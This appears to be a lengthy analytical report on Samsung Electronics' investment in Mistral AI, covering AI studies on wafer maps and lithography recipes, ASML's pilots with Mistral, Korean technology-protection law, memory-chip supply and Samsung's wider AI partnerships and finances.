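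In *WaferSAGE*, Xu and Lian (2026), two engineers at the Chinese foundry Shanghai Huahong Grace, trained a small open model to answer questions about wafer maps. The model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, has 4 billion weights. Its score rose from about 4.0 to 6.49 out of 10. Nearly all of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, and a second stage of reinforcement learning added 0.009. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.15 with no such training.

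The test had 324 questions on 54 wafer maps from public collections, and a third AI model graded the answers. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the descriptions behind the training examples and drafted the marking criteria, which may have favoured it. The small model beat an open model with 106 billion weights, which scored 4.75, so specialised training can matter more than size. It did not beat the best closed model, although Xu and Lian suggest small models can surpass closed ones on such tasks.

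The largest measured improvement is in optical proximity correction (OPC), a task between design and manufacturing. Light bends around the fine features of the mask that carries a chip's pattern, so the printed shapes differ from the intended ones. OPC distorts the mask in advance to compensate. Engineers control it with a recipe that can be thousands of lines long, and a rule that fixes one spot can spoil another.

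In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, running on four local processors, to edit such recipes. After each edit, a commercial simulator predicted where the printed edges would fall. The model recorded what had worked and used those notes in the next attempt. It had ten attempts on each of 20 small pieces of chip layout. The table gives the largest edge error in each piece, averaged across pieces, for two layers of the chip.

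| Method | Error in the transistor gate layer | Error in the first metal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Conventional numerical search | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Language model with editing tools but little guidance or memory | 17.3 nm | 19.6 nm |
| Full system | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

The model with editing tools alone did little better than the numerical search, so most of the improvement came from adding manuals, layout analysis and note-keeping. That is encouraging for Samsung, which has decades of such material. However, Li and colleagues used an academic version of 45-nanometre technology, several generations behind the chips Samsung hopes to improve, and measured simulated shapes rather than printed wafers.

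### Measured results in chip design

The evidence on chip design is harder to apply to Samsung because models have improved quickly and writing a circuit description is only a small part of the work. *ChipBench* (January 2026) is a set of design problems meant to be closer to industrial work than earlier tests. The best system of cooperating AI agents solved 37% of its circuit-writing problems, compared with 95% on an older, easier test. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on the choice of problems.

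*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (October 2026) reported that AI agents were already suitable for some analogue circuit work: choosing component sizes, moving an existing design to a new process with a reference to follow, and drawing layouts that pass the standard rule checks. It also reported that they were not reliable at checking their own work or deciding when to stop, so those tasks should stay with people or an independent supervisor.

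Companies that sell chip-design software report much larger gains. Synopsys, for example, claims to have made one part of the design process up to 50 times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) argues that such figures do not measure the time to deliver a whole chip, because engineers still have to verify every change. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects worked the first time they were manufactured, and 75% ran late. Faster drafting helps little if verification is the bottleneck. The same is true of manufacturing, where an advanced wafer spends months in the plant and engineers have to confirm a proposed fix on real wafers.

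### ASML's experience with Mistral

ASML, also a large shareholder in Mistral, has worked with the company since September 2025, when it announced plans to use Mistral's models in its products, research and operations. The first uses were fairly modest. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists agents that look for software problems, analysis of machine logs to find the causes of faults, and automatic writing of technical documents.

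In its first results, published in June, ASML (2026) reported that Mistral's models had helped identify certain faults in its machines more than 70% faster in early pilots, with the same accuracy as engineers. The two companies are also working on OPC recipes, the task Li and colleagues studied, and in January they completed an early validation of their first tool with a customer. They are also working on inspecting printed wafers.

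The diagnostic result is probably the best evidence that Mistral can help Samsung, because Samsung uses ASML's machines and also wants to find the causes of faults from machine logs. But ASML did not say how many faults it tested, which kinds it left out or how long diagnosis used to take. It did not name the customer or publish figures for the OPC tool. ASML also has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. In the same article, it reported better settings for the light source in its most advanced machines but did not connect that work with Mistral.

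Samsung's results may be even harder to judge from outside, because the company does not publish its products' yields, and yields normally rise as engineers gain experience with a new process. To show that Mistral's models had raised yields, Samsung would have to compare similar production lines with and without the models.

### Keeping the data inside Samsung

Samsung's main argument for on-premises AI is security. According to 박, the DS Division has had difficulty using outside AI services for central tasks such as analysing yields because its work includes many "national core technologies", which Korean law protects.

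South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology allows the government to list technologies that could seriously harm national security or the economy if leaked abroad. The list includes the design and manufacture of advanced memory chips. A company that wants to transfer a listed technology to a foreign company must notify the government first, or get its approval if public research money helped develop the technology. Since July 2025, illegally taking a listed technology abroad has carried a prison sentence of at least three years and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (about €4 million).

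The law allows AI but makes it very risky to send process data to a server abroad. Samsung can remove that risk by running the models on its own machines in Korea. But Mistral is a foreign company and usually places its engineers inside customers' teams. If they worked directly with protected data, Samsung might have to treat this as a transfer of technology. To avoid this, Samsung's own staff could handle the protected data while Mistral's engineers provide tools and test them on less sensitive material. The trained models' weights would also need protection, since researchers have shown that language models can reproduce passages from their training text.

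Samsung's DS Division began allowing employees to use ChatGPT in March 2023. Within about three weeks, Korean newspapers reported three incidents in which employees entered confidential material. In two of them, employees pasted in source code, including code for identifying faulty equipment, and in the third, an employee entered a record of an internal meeting to get minutes written. In May 2023 Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete data on another company's servers.

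These employees were trying to fix code and save time, and an internal model could have done the same jobs without sending anything outside the company. But an internal model would not stop someone who meant to steal. In Korea's best-known chip leaks, prosecutors have accused former employees of taking technology to Chinese competitors. An assistant that can search every document might make such theft easier, unless Samsung limits what each employee can retrieve.

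### The case for a stronger model

Security concerns explain why Samsung wanted AI on its own premises, but not why it chose Mistral. When Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025, Mistral said the model ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Most of the models above it were Chinese. That ranking is a year old, but in July 2026 The Next Web still judged Mistral's models to be behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

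Since 2025 Google has also offered Gemini, a closed model, on servers inside customers' own data centres, including servers with no internet connection. This would meet the requirement that data stay inside Samsung, but Samsung would not receive weights that it could examine, retrain as it liked and keep if the supplier changed its terms. Open weights therefore explain Samsung's choice better than on-premises use alone, and 장 also reported that they were a major factor in the decision.

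Chinese open-weight models offer the same freedom. Xu and Lian, and Li and colleagues, built on Qwen, and a model on an isolated server cannot send data back to its maker. Samsung may have worried about hard-to-find flaws in a model's weights, or about the reaction of American foundry customers whose designs the model would process. It has not publicly given either reason. A downloaded model also comes without engineers to help adapt it, whereas Mistral sells that help and has already worked with ASML.

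Samsung also has its own family of models, Gauss, which it introduced in November 2023, with a second version a year later. It has used them mainly for programming, office work and features of its consumer products. The September statement did not mention Gauss or explain why Samsung needed another company's model. Samsung's decision to pay for outside help suggests that it expected developing Gauss further for its chip plants to be slower or less effective.

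Samsung could also have chosen a Korean partner. 장 suggested that Samsung preferred Mistral partly because the two compete less directly. Samsung had worked with Naver on an AI chip called Mach, but they ended the project in 2024 after reportedly disagreeing about the product's competitiveness and who could buy it.

The studies of wafer maps and OPC recipes both suggest that a weaker general model can become useful with the right training, data and tools. The starting model may still matter, since Gemini 3 Flash beat the specially trained Qwen model, and a stronger open model with the same training might also have done better. Mistral's advantage for Samsung is therefore probably its combination of open weights, engineering help and experience with ASML, rather than the quality of its models.

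Samsung can also keep its document search, sensor connections, training examples and tests separate from Mistral Large, so that it can try the same system with another model if Mistral's proves to be the wrong choice. It would have to repeat the fine-tuning, but it would keep most of the work that makes a model useful in a chip plant. Whether Samsung can do this depends on who owns the platforms the two companies build together, which they have not disclosed.

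## Whether owning part of Mistral helps Samsung sell chips

Samsung's stake may bring it some chip sales, but probably too few to explain the investment. Most of the fast memory in Mistral's data centres arrives inside Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia chooses who makes it. Memory is also so scarce that Samsung has little trouble selling what it produces. Mistral may gain more, because having a memory maker as a shareholder could help it get scarce parts.

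The commercial argument for the deal has four steps:

1. Mistral is building large data centres.
2. These need memory, storage and perhaps custom chips, all of which Samsung makes.
3. Samsung is more likely to win the orders because it owns shares in Mistral.
4. The extra sales justify the investment.

Kwon made much of this argument on the day of the round but did not report any orders.

### Mistral's data centres

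Mistral decided to build its own computing service in April 2025 and received its first Nvidia racks that July, according to Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*. Outside customers started using it in March 2026. In August 2026, Stanciuc wrote in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that almost none of the gigawatt of computing capacity Mistral wants by 2030 existed yet.

The first large site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel near Paris, has an initial capacity of 44 megawatts, only 4.4% of the 2030 target. Vucense, a technology website, reports 13,800 processors there, all Nvidia GB300s. Mistral borrowed $830 million for this site and in February committed €1.2 billion to a data centre that it will lease from the Swedish company EcoDataCenter, according to Best Practice AI's *What is the recent moves by Mistral to raise finance?*. Vucense gives €1.4 billion for the Swedish commitment,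 probably because it put a euro sign on the dollar amount.

Vucense also lists a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris that Mistral is planning with Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. The campus should start operating by 2028. Its capacity would exceed Mistral's whole target for 2030, so the partners presumably intend much of it for other users.

Mistral has sold some of its computing capacity before building it. Under its July agreement with Microsoft, Mistral will add thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, the generation after those near Paris, and Microsoft will use part of the capacity (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026). The companies did not disclose the deal's exact value or the amount of computing power (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*).

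Five European organisations followed in August: ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. They bought what Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) calls European Compute Units, which entitle them to capacity over several years. Stanciuc reported that the commitments last about five years and that customers cannot leave early. Mistral will need to show lenders such contracts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, the whole Series D would pay for 60 to 70 megawatts, with nothing left for research or staff.

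Mistral is therefore buying hardware, and Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*, reported that it would use the new money to buy more. But its purchases over the next year or two will probably be modest by industry standards, and the much larger ones planned for later depend on money it has not yet raised. Mistral also says that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, which need memory that Mistral does not buy.

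### Who chooses the memory

William Blair, an American investment bank, explains that manufacturers build HBM into the same package as the processor. Nvidia tests each memory maker's HBM, buys it and sells the finished package, so a customer cannot ask for the same processor with Samsung's memory instead of SK Hynix's.

Nvidia makes every AI processor that Mistral lists for its computing service. *Samsung's NVIDIA partnership deepens with next-gen NAND shipments* (Farooqui, 2026) notes that Samsung already sells Nvidia HBM and other memory, so some of these processors may contain Samsung's HBM. But Samsung won those orders from Nvidia, and a stake in Mistral doesn't increase them.

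Mistral has more choice over the rest of a server. The exception is its GB200 and GB300 systems, which combine Nvidia's AI processors with Grace, a general-purpose processor whose memory Nvidia also selects. Mistral's other servers use x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make, with standard memory modules that the server maker or data-centre operator can buy from any supplier. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors typically has two to four terabytes of standard memory, in addition to about 2.3 terabytes of HBM.

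Operators can usually choose their storage drives as well, though Nvidia is becoming more involved. *Samsung starts making this key component for NVIDIA's next-gen AI chip* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in July that Samsung had begun mass-producing solid-state drives for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

| Component | Who usually chooses the supplier | Could Mistral give the order to Samsung? |
|---|---|---|
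| HBM in Nvidia's processors | Nvidia | No |
| Memory for Nvidia's Grace processors | Nvidia | No |
| Memory modules in x86 servers | Server maker or data-centre operator | Yes |
| Solid-state drives | Server maker or operator, and Nvidia for some systems | Often |
| HBM for a chip designed by Mistral | Mistral and its design partners | Yes, if it develops such a chip |

AI developers sometimes deal directly with memory makers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy memory from Samsung and SK Hynix as unfinished wafers, without specifying what kind of memory they would be made into. Contrary Research cites reports that OpenAI planned to take up to 900,000 wafers a month, or 40% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of working memory. Mistral could make a similar agreement on a far smaller scale.

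This makes the reports of Mistral's talks at Hwaseong in April a little puzzling. The Investor expected Mistral's data centres to increase demand for HBM, and SamMobile (2026) reported speculation that Mistral wanted to secure HBM4, the newest version. But Mistral has no use for separately bought HBM unless it is having its own AI processor made. The talks may have been about server memory and storage, or a future chip, or the industry sources may have assumed that an AI company visiting Samsung wanted HBM. No report gave a quantity, a price or a delivery date, and Mistral has not publicly said that it will buy memory directly from Samsung.

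### A chip designed by Mistral

Neither company has announced a custom chip or an order for Samsung's foundry. The Investor and SamMobile both wrote in April that such a deal was possible, but only if Mistral decided to design its own AI processor.

Such a decision would make the commercial argument much stronger, because Mistral would then choose who supplied the HBM and who manufactured the processor, and Samsung could offer to do both. Samsung's foundry business would benefit from the order, since it is much smaller than its Taiwanese rival TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. During a shortage, a promise of HBM might persuade a customer that would otherwise prefer TSMC to choose Samsung's foundry.

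An advanced AI processor usually takes two years or more to design and costs hundreds of millions of dollars before any are sold. Mistral would have to spread that cost over far fewer processors than Google or Amazon, which design their own. A gigawatt would power roughly 300,000 processors at the same power use per processor as the site near Paris, and Mistral has already promised to fill part of its capacity with Nvidia's. A foundry order is possible, but it would probably bring Samsung little revenue before the end of the decade.

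### Selling into a shortage

Memory prices began to climb in September 2025. According to Contrary Research, the storage maker Sandisk raised prices by 10%, and Micron raised its prices by 30% within the next two weeks. AI companies were ordering more memory of every kind, and HBM made the shortage worse because it takes up about three times as much wafer space as ordinary DRAM of the same capacity. Memory makers could not quickly produce more of both because a new plant takes years to build.

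Revenue at Samsung's DS Division was 357% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Kyal (2026), an analyst at S&P's research service Visible Alpha. For the third quarter, Samsung expected its sales of HBM4 to triple but its total DRAM shipments, measured by capacity, to grow by only a mid-single-digit percentage. Higher prices must therefore explain much of the increase in revenue.

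A company in this position can find buyers without buying shares in its customers. Memory that Samsung sells to Mistral cannot go to another buyer, so Samsung gains only if Mistral pays more or is a better customer in some other way.

But the memory shortage will eventually end. Memory makers tend to build too many plants in good years, and Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won in 2023, after the previous boom. Mistral plans to add most of its capacity towards 2030, when memory may be plentiful again and Samsung may be looking for customers. A good relationship could help then, but Mistral would still have a strong incentive to buy from the cheapest supplier. A long-term contract with minimum purchases would protect Samsung much better than shares.

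Mistral has a more immediate reason to want the relationship, because a data centre cannot open on time without memory and storage, and larger customers can outbid Mistral for both. Leprince-Ringuet argued in July that an investment from Samsung would give Mistral "a significant strategic asset" for this reason, and compared it with Micron's June investment in Anthropic. On this view, Samsung was offering access to memory as well as money, which might help explain why Mistral wanted it as lead investor.

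The shares themselves give Samsung very little reason to favour Mistral. Suppose Samsung owns 4.8% of the company, the stake that €1 billion would have bought, and sells it memory for €10 million less than another customer would pay. Samsung's share of Mistral's gain is €480,000, so Samsung loses more than €9.5 million overall. Similarly, if Samsung delivers late and Mistral loses money, Samsung bears less than a twentieth of that loss through its shares.

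Samsung could more easily reserve parts for Mistral at the full market price. This would cost Samsung almost nothing and could be valuable to a small buyer. But Mistral could rely on it only if a contract set quantities, delivery dates and penalties for missing them. Even then, the arrangement would cover only the parts that Mistral or its server makers buy. A shortage of HBM would affect Mistral by limiting the supply of Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia decides which of its customers get those first.

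Mistral's other partners provide mixed evidence on whether owning shares helps a supplier win business. Nvidia is a shareholder and supplies all of Mistral's listed AI processors, but it dominates the market and would probably have supplied them anyway. Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* reports that Microsoft promised Mistral billions of dollars without buying more shares, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, confirmed. SK Hynix and Micron can also sell to Mistral without owning a stake.

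### Whether the sales could pay for the shares

The site near Paris gives a rough idea of how much money is involved. Each GB300 processor has eight stacks of HBM, so the site's 13,800 processors contain about 110,000 stacks. Korean newspapers reported prices of around $560 for a stack of HBM4 in late 2025. Even at $1,000 a stack, to allow for later price rises, all the HBM on the site would have cost about $110 million. The DS Division took in nearly that much every two and a half hours in the second quarter of 2026.

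A full gigawatt would need about 23 times as much HBM, worth about $2.5 billion at the same price. Mistral would buy it over several years, and Samsung would have to share the orders with two competitors. Standard memory and storage would add to the total, perhaps substantially, but the sales would still be small for Samsung. Only the profit on sales that Samsung would not otherwise have made counts as a return on the investment, and in a shortage there may be hardly any such sales.

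Chip sales do not have to repay the whole investment, though, because Samsung also received shares that it may later sell at a profit. Funds managed by BlackRock, which have no chips to sell, bought shares in the same round, presumably at the same price. If so, Samsung did not pay extra for the chance of future orders. It can reasonably hope for orders, but the deal does not depend on them.

### Circular financing

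Critics of the AI boom often object to circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to a customer that uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests €1 billion in an AI company, which spends €400 million of it on chips that cost the chipmaker €200 million to produce. The chipmaker reports €400 million of sales and €200 million of profit, and still owns shares that it values at €1 billion. But it has spent €1.2 billion in cash and received only €400 million, which came from its own investment.

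This can work out well if the AI company succeeds and the shares hold their value. If it fails, the chipmaker loses both €800 million and a customer, and its earlier sales turn out to have been poor evidence of demand. Something similar happened to telecoms-equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel around 2000, after they lent money to young network operators that bought their equipment.

Samsung has invested new money in a company that buys hardware, which fits part of the pattern. But Mistral has not disclosed any commitment to spend that money on Samsung's chips.

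Some of the money will probably return to Samsung through Nvidia. If the $830 million loan paid for the whole site near Paris and HBM cost $1,000 a stack, HBM made up about 13% of the site's cost. If Samsung supplied a third of that HBM, it received about €4 of every €100 that Mistral spent. Server memory and storage could raise the figure, but Samsung would still get back far less than half of its investment. Samsung could have sold the same memory to someone else during the shortage, so the investment would hardly have inflated its sales. The criticism would be much stronger if a contract required Mistral to buy from Samsung, especially after the shortage ended. For now it applies better to Nvidia, which owns shares in Mistral and sells it the most expensive part of each data centre.

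Samsung is the customer in the only business that it and Mistral have announced, so any circularity would affect Mistral's sales rather than Samsung's. ASML is in a similar position, since it led the Series C and later reserved some of the computing capacity that Mistral is building. Stanciuc argued that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of wider market demand than an order from a company with no stake.

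Such orders can also support the value of the investor's own shares. Mistral's €21 billion valuation is about 24 times the $1 billion in annual recurring revenue it expects to reach by the end of 2026. If Samsung paid Mistral €10 million a year and investors valued that revenue at the same multiple, Mistral's valuation would rise by about €240 million. A 4.8% stake would gain more than €11 million on paper, more than Samsung paid that year. Investors might well value revenue from a shareholder at a lower multiple, but they would need to know how much of it there was, and neither Samsung nor Mistral has said what Samsung will pay.

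## The deal within Samsung's AI and semiconductor strategy

Samsung Electronics has made agreements with three leading AI developers in less than a year, first with OpenAI and Anthropic and then with Mistral. Mistral is by far the smallest of the three, but it is the only one whose funding round Samsung led and the only one whose models Samsung has announced it will use in its chip plants. The highest sum reported in the press for Samsung's investment equals less than a day and a half of its recent operating profit, so the investment need not be part of a larger strategy.

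### OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral

News about "Samsung" and AI can refer to Samsung Electronics or Samsung SDS. Samsung Electronics makes chips and bought the Mistral shares. Samsung SDS is a separately listed affiliate that runs computer systems for the Samsung group and sells IT services to other businesses. Samsung Electronics owns a little under a quarter of Samsung SDS.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral |
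|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Did Samsung Electronics buy shares? | None announced | Yes, as one of many investors | Yes, as lead investor |
| Amount disclosed | No investment announced | No; press reports say several trillion won | No; press reports say up to about €1 billion |
| Chips from Samsung Electronics | Memory, under a letter of intent | No order announced; press reports of talks on a custom chip | No order announced; press reports of talks on memory |
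| Models used | ChatGPT, which Samsung was considering for wider use | Claude, at 20 Samsung affiliates | Mistral Large, in the DS Division |
| Role of Samsung SDS | Resells ChatGPT Enterprise and helps design data centres | Uses Claude, sells related services and owns shares | None announced |

The OpenAI agreement is mainly about supplying Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the American software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years (The Asia Business Daily, *Samsung Forms Comprehensive Partnership with OpenAI, Supports 'Stargate Project' and More*). Samsung (2025) announced a letter of intent, which normally does not oblige anyone to buy. Samsung promised to help meet OpenAI's projected demand of up to 900,000 memory wafers a month but did not say how many it would supply.

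Samsung SDS also signed the letter, as did the group's construction and shipbuilding companies, which will work with OpenAI on floating data centres. Samsung did not mention buying shares in OpenAI.

If press reports are right, Samsung has invested more in Anthropic than in Mistral. Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in its Series H at a valuation of $965 billion and listed Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as "strategic infrastructure partners", but did not say how much each invested. Industry sources told Financial News (2026) that Samsung Electronics had invested several trillion won, the most of the three memory makers. An investment of 3 trillion won, for example, would buy about 0.2% of Anthropic. The €1 billion that Samsung reportedly considered investing in Mistral is about half as much but would buy nearly 5% of the company.

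Anthropic is also likely to need far more chips than Mistral. Its agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom cover up to ten gigawatts of computing capacity, ten times what Mistral hopes to have by 2030. But Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, were already among Samsung's five largest customers in the first nine months of 2026, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026). Anthropic will therefore get much of its memory through companies that buy from Samsung anyway, just as Mistral gets its HBM through Nvidia.

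Samsung's foundry could gain more directly. Anthropic referred to its new partners' role in supplying logic chips as well as memory, and Samsung is the only one of the three with an advanced foundry. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Foundry Likely to Win Anthropic "Claude AI Chip" Orders* explained that this wording led to speculation about a manufacturing order. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round* also expected the investment to help bring about a chip deal. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported actual negotiations. That report is stronger evidence than anything published about a chip for Mistral, though talks often fail.

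Samsung SDS signed its own partnership with Anthropic in July. 이데일리's *삼성SDS, 앤스로픽과 손잡고 '클로드' 확산…국내 엔터프라이즈 AI 시장 공략 강화* (2026) described the partnership as a push into the Korean business market. Samsung SDS provides Anthropic's Claude to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung affiliates. It tried the product on its own staff first, and nearly half of the active users adopted Claude Code, a programming tool.

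In November, *삼성SDS, 앤스로픽 주주 됐다…890억 지분 확보* (서, 2026) reported that SDS had acquired about 89 billion won of Anthropic shares ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing. This purchase is separate from Samsung Electronics' investment in May and apparently far smaller. Based on its stake in SDS, Samsung Electronics' indirect interest in these shares is worth roughly 20 billion won.

Samsung's affiliates kept working with the American developers when Samsung Electronics chose Mistral. A few hours before Mistral announced the Series D, Samsung SDS said it would expand its cooperation with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung SDS to expand partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic to drive AI transformation* (2026).

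### What is different about Mistral

Samsung joined Anthropic's Series H alongside its two main memory rivals, SK Hynix and Micron, so its shares gave it no obvious advantage over them. Neither rival is among the 23 investors that Mistral named. If being a shareholder helps a memory maker, Samsung is the only one of the three with that advantage at Mistral.

The first user of Mistral's models will be the DS Division, which earns nearly all of Samsung Electronics' profit and will use them in its own work. SDS, by contrast, took up Claude as a service for its staff and customers. Choi described the planned result of the Mistral deal as an in-house model exclusively for Samsung Electronics. That exclusivity would not prevent Mistral from building another model for a competitor, but it goes further than buying access to a product that anyone can use.

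OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger potential sources of demand for chips than Mistral, and Samsung reportedly invested more in Anthropic without leading a round. These two differences matter more than Samsung's lead role in Mistral's Series D. That role shows that Samsung was willing to back the round publicly and probably to examine Mistral closely, but not that Mistral is its most important AI partner.

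### A company that lives on memory

Samsung Electronics made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026. It was the first technology company to pass 100 trillion won in a quarter, and its profit exceeded the best quarterly profits of Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, according to 홍 (2026), in *엔비디아·애플도 뛰어 넘었다…3Q 영업익 '107.4조' 신기록 [삼성전자 '꿈의 실적' 현실화①]*.

정 (2026) reported in *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임…스마트폰·가전 적자 '극과 극'* that the DS Division earned 106.5 trillion won, or 99.1%, of this operating profit. The rest of the company made less than 1 trillion won. The division's operating margin was about 72%, which is unusually high for a manufacturer.

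High memory prices explain most of this. In the first nine months of the year, Samsung's average memory price was about 3.7 times the 2025 average, according to 박. Samsung's memory sales in that period were 336 trillion won. The same shipments would have brought in about 91 trillion won at 2025 prices. The difference of 245 trillion won is almost as large as Samsung's total operating profit for the nine months, 254 trillion won.

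The same prices hurt Samsung's phone business, which has to buy memory. The phone and network businesses lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter, after a profit of 3.6 trillion won a year earlier, according to 남궁 (2026), in *[삼성전자 3분기 실적] MX, 폴더블로 적자폭 축소…연말 성수기 수익성 방어 '총력'*. It was their second quarterly loss in a row, although sales rose. The phones could in principle use Mistral's models, as Kwon suggested in September, but Samsung has announced no such plan. Its main outside partner for phone AI is Google.

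#### SK Hynix and HBM

SK Hynix, Samsung's Korean rival, led the HBM market during the first years of the AI boom. The research firm Counterpoint put SK Hynix's share at 62% and Samsung's at 17% for the second quarter of 2025. Samsung had struggled to get an earlier generation of HBM through Nvidia's tests.

Samsung has since recovered some ground with HBM4. It greatly increased its HBM4 sales in the third quarter of 2026, and 정 expected competition with SK Hynix to intensify. Samsung's share of the DRAM market by value rose from 34.0% in 2025 to 38.3%. It has also sold all the HBM it plans to supply in 2027, according to a headline in 이데일리's *반도체로만 3분기 106조 번 삼성전자…“내년 공급 부족 더 심해진다”(종합)* (2026).

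Yield is especially important in HBM because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Suppose a stack has 12 layers and each is added successfully 99% of the time. About 89% of stacks (0.99¹²) would work. Raising the success rate for each layer to 99.5% would increase that share to about 94%, giving the manufacturer about 6% more stacks to sell.

박 reported that Samsung's existing memory lines were in use 100% of the available time, so the company cannot make more chips by running them longer. Until new plants open, improving yield is one of the few ways to increase output, and Samsung can sell every additional chip.

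The possibility of raising memory output is the best strategic argument for the work with Mistral. Samsung sold 140.7 trillion won of memory in the third quarter, so another 1% of output at the same prices would have added about 1.4 trillion won in that quarter, nearly as much as Samsung reportedly considered investing in Mistral. Most of the gain would be profit, because Samsung would already have paid for processing the wafers. Nobody has shown that Mistral's models can raise output by even 1%, however, and the gain would come from using the models, which Samsung could have done without buying shares.

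#### TSMC and the foundry

Samsung is much further behind in manufacturing chips for other companies. It was second in the foundry market in 2025 with a share of 7.2%, compared with about 70% for TSMC, according to The Star's *Samsung, SK Hynix acquire stakes in Anthropic* (2026).

고 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 107조 벌었는데···이익 99% 반도체 쏠림* that the foundry and the unit that designs Samsung's own logic chips still lost money in the third quarter. 정 was more cautious, because Samsung does not publish either unit's profit or loss. Both accounts allow for a smaller loss than before, and Samsung did report a large improvement at the foundry.

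Some of that improvement came from memory. Each HBM4 stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that connects it to the processor. Samsung makes the base die in its own foundry, while SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC. The foundry also won orders for Samsung's most advanced process, 2-nanometre, including from a large cloud company. A $16.5 billion contract with Tesla runs until 2033.

A few large orders from AI developers could fill foundry plants that Samsung has already paid for. But Samsung has to persuade customers that it can make their chips reliably, and its yields on advanced logic chips have been a common reason for doubt. If Mistral's models helped improve those yields, Samsung could win orders from companies with no connection to Mistral. This is probably a more realistic way to increase foundry sales than making a chip designed by Mistral.

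### The size of the investment

In the first nine months of 2026, Samsung spent 57 trillion won on plants and equipment, 93% of it for chips. It spent another 41.8 trillion won on research and development, more than in all of 2025.

In June, at an event in the presidential office, Samsung presented a much larger plan, which it called an investment vision for South Korea from 2026 to 2040. Its *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026) puts the total at about 2,450 trillion won, including 2,100 trillion won for chips. Most of the money is for the planned chip cluster at Yongin, south of Seoul, and for existing chip sites. The plan also includes an HBM plant and a new chip cluster in the south-western city of Gwangju.

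The total averages 163 trillion won a year, more than twice Samsung's current rate of capital spending worldwide. Samsung calls the plan a guideline that may change with the market, so it is better evidence of the company's priorities than of what it will spend.

The Mistral investment is tiny by comparison. The table lists it as €1 billion (about 1.6 trillion won), which is the reported maximum, not a confirmed amount.

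| Samsung Electronics | Amount | €1 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, third quarter of 2026 | 107.4 trillion won | 1.5% |
| Research and development, January to September 2026 | 41.8 trillion won | 3.7% |
| Capital spending, January to September 2026 | 56.9 trillion won | 2.8% |
| Domestic investment plan, 2026 to 2040 | 2,450 trillion won | 0.06% |

At the third quarter's rate, Samsung earns €1 billion of operating profit in about 32 hours. The entire round would have cost it only 4.4% of that quarter's operating profit, and Samsung paid less than that because other investors took part. The uncertainty about Samsung's stake therefore matters a great deal for its influence over Mistral but hardly at all for its finances.

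The investment did not take money away from chip plants either. Samsung's operating profit in the first nine months was about four and a half times its capital spending, and the main limit on new plants in a boom is the time it takes to build and equip them.

### AI in all of Samsung's work

Samsung wants to use AI in much more than chipmaking. Its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, told the company this year to bring AI into every part of its work, from research and production to marketing and support, according to 박. In June, the Samsung group made this a formal programme, called "AI transformation", for all its affiliates.

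The DS Division had started earlier. In October 2025, Samsung and Nvidia announced plans for a computing facility with more than 50,000 Nvidia processors to help design chips and run chip plants. The processors probably cost more than the reported ceiling on the Mistral investment. Samsung has not said whether Mistral's models will run on them, but such a facility could handle both training and daily use.

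The agreements with model developers fit the programme fairly sensibly. Claude Enterprise runs on servers outside the customer's own sites, which is acceptable for many office and programming tasks but not for the DS Division's process data. That would explain why the Samsung group pays for both Claude and Mistral.

But a company-wide programme can also produce a lot of overlap. Samsung Electronics has its own Gauss models, uses Google's on its phones and has considered ChatGPT for its offices. Outsiders cannot tell whether one team decided which model suits each job, or whether each business chose its own supplier and head office later described those choices as a company-wide transformation.

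### A plan or a set of small bets

Korean press coverage mostly presents the Mistral deal as part of a plan for Samsung to supply AI developers, own stakes in them and use their technology, with each role meant to strengthen the others. Kwon thought the deal could turn Samsung from a hardware supplier into a partner that builds AI infrastructure with the developers. 박 described an exchange in which Samsung gains future chip customers and uses their technology to make better chips. An industry official made a similar case for the Anthropic investment in May, telling the Korean news agency Yonhap that it was "not a simple equity stake", according to The Star.

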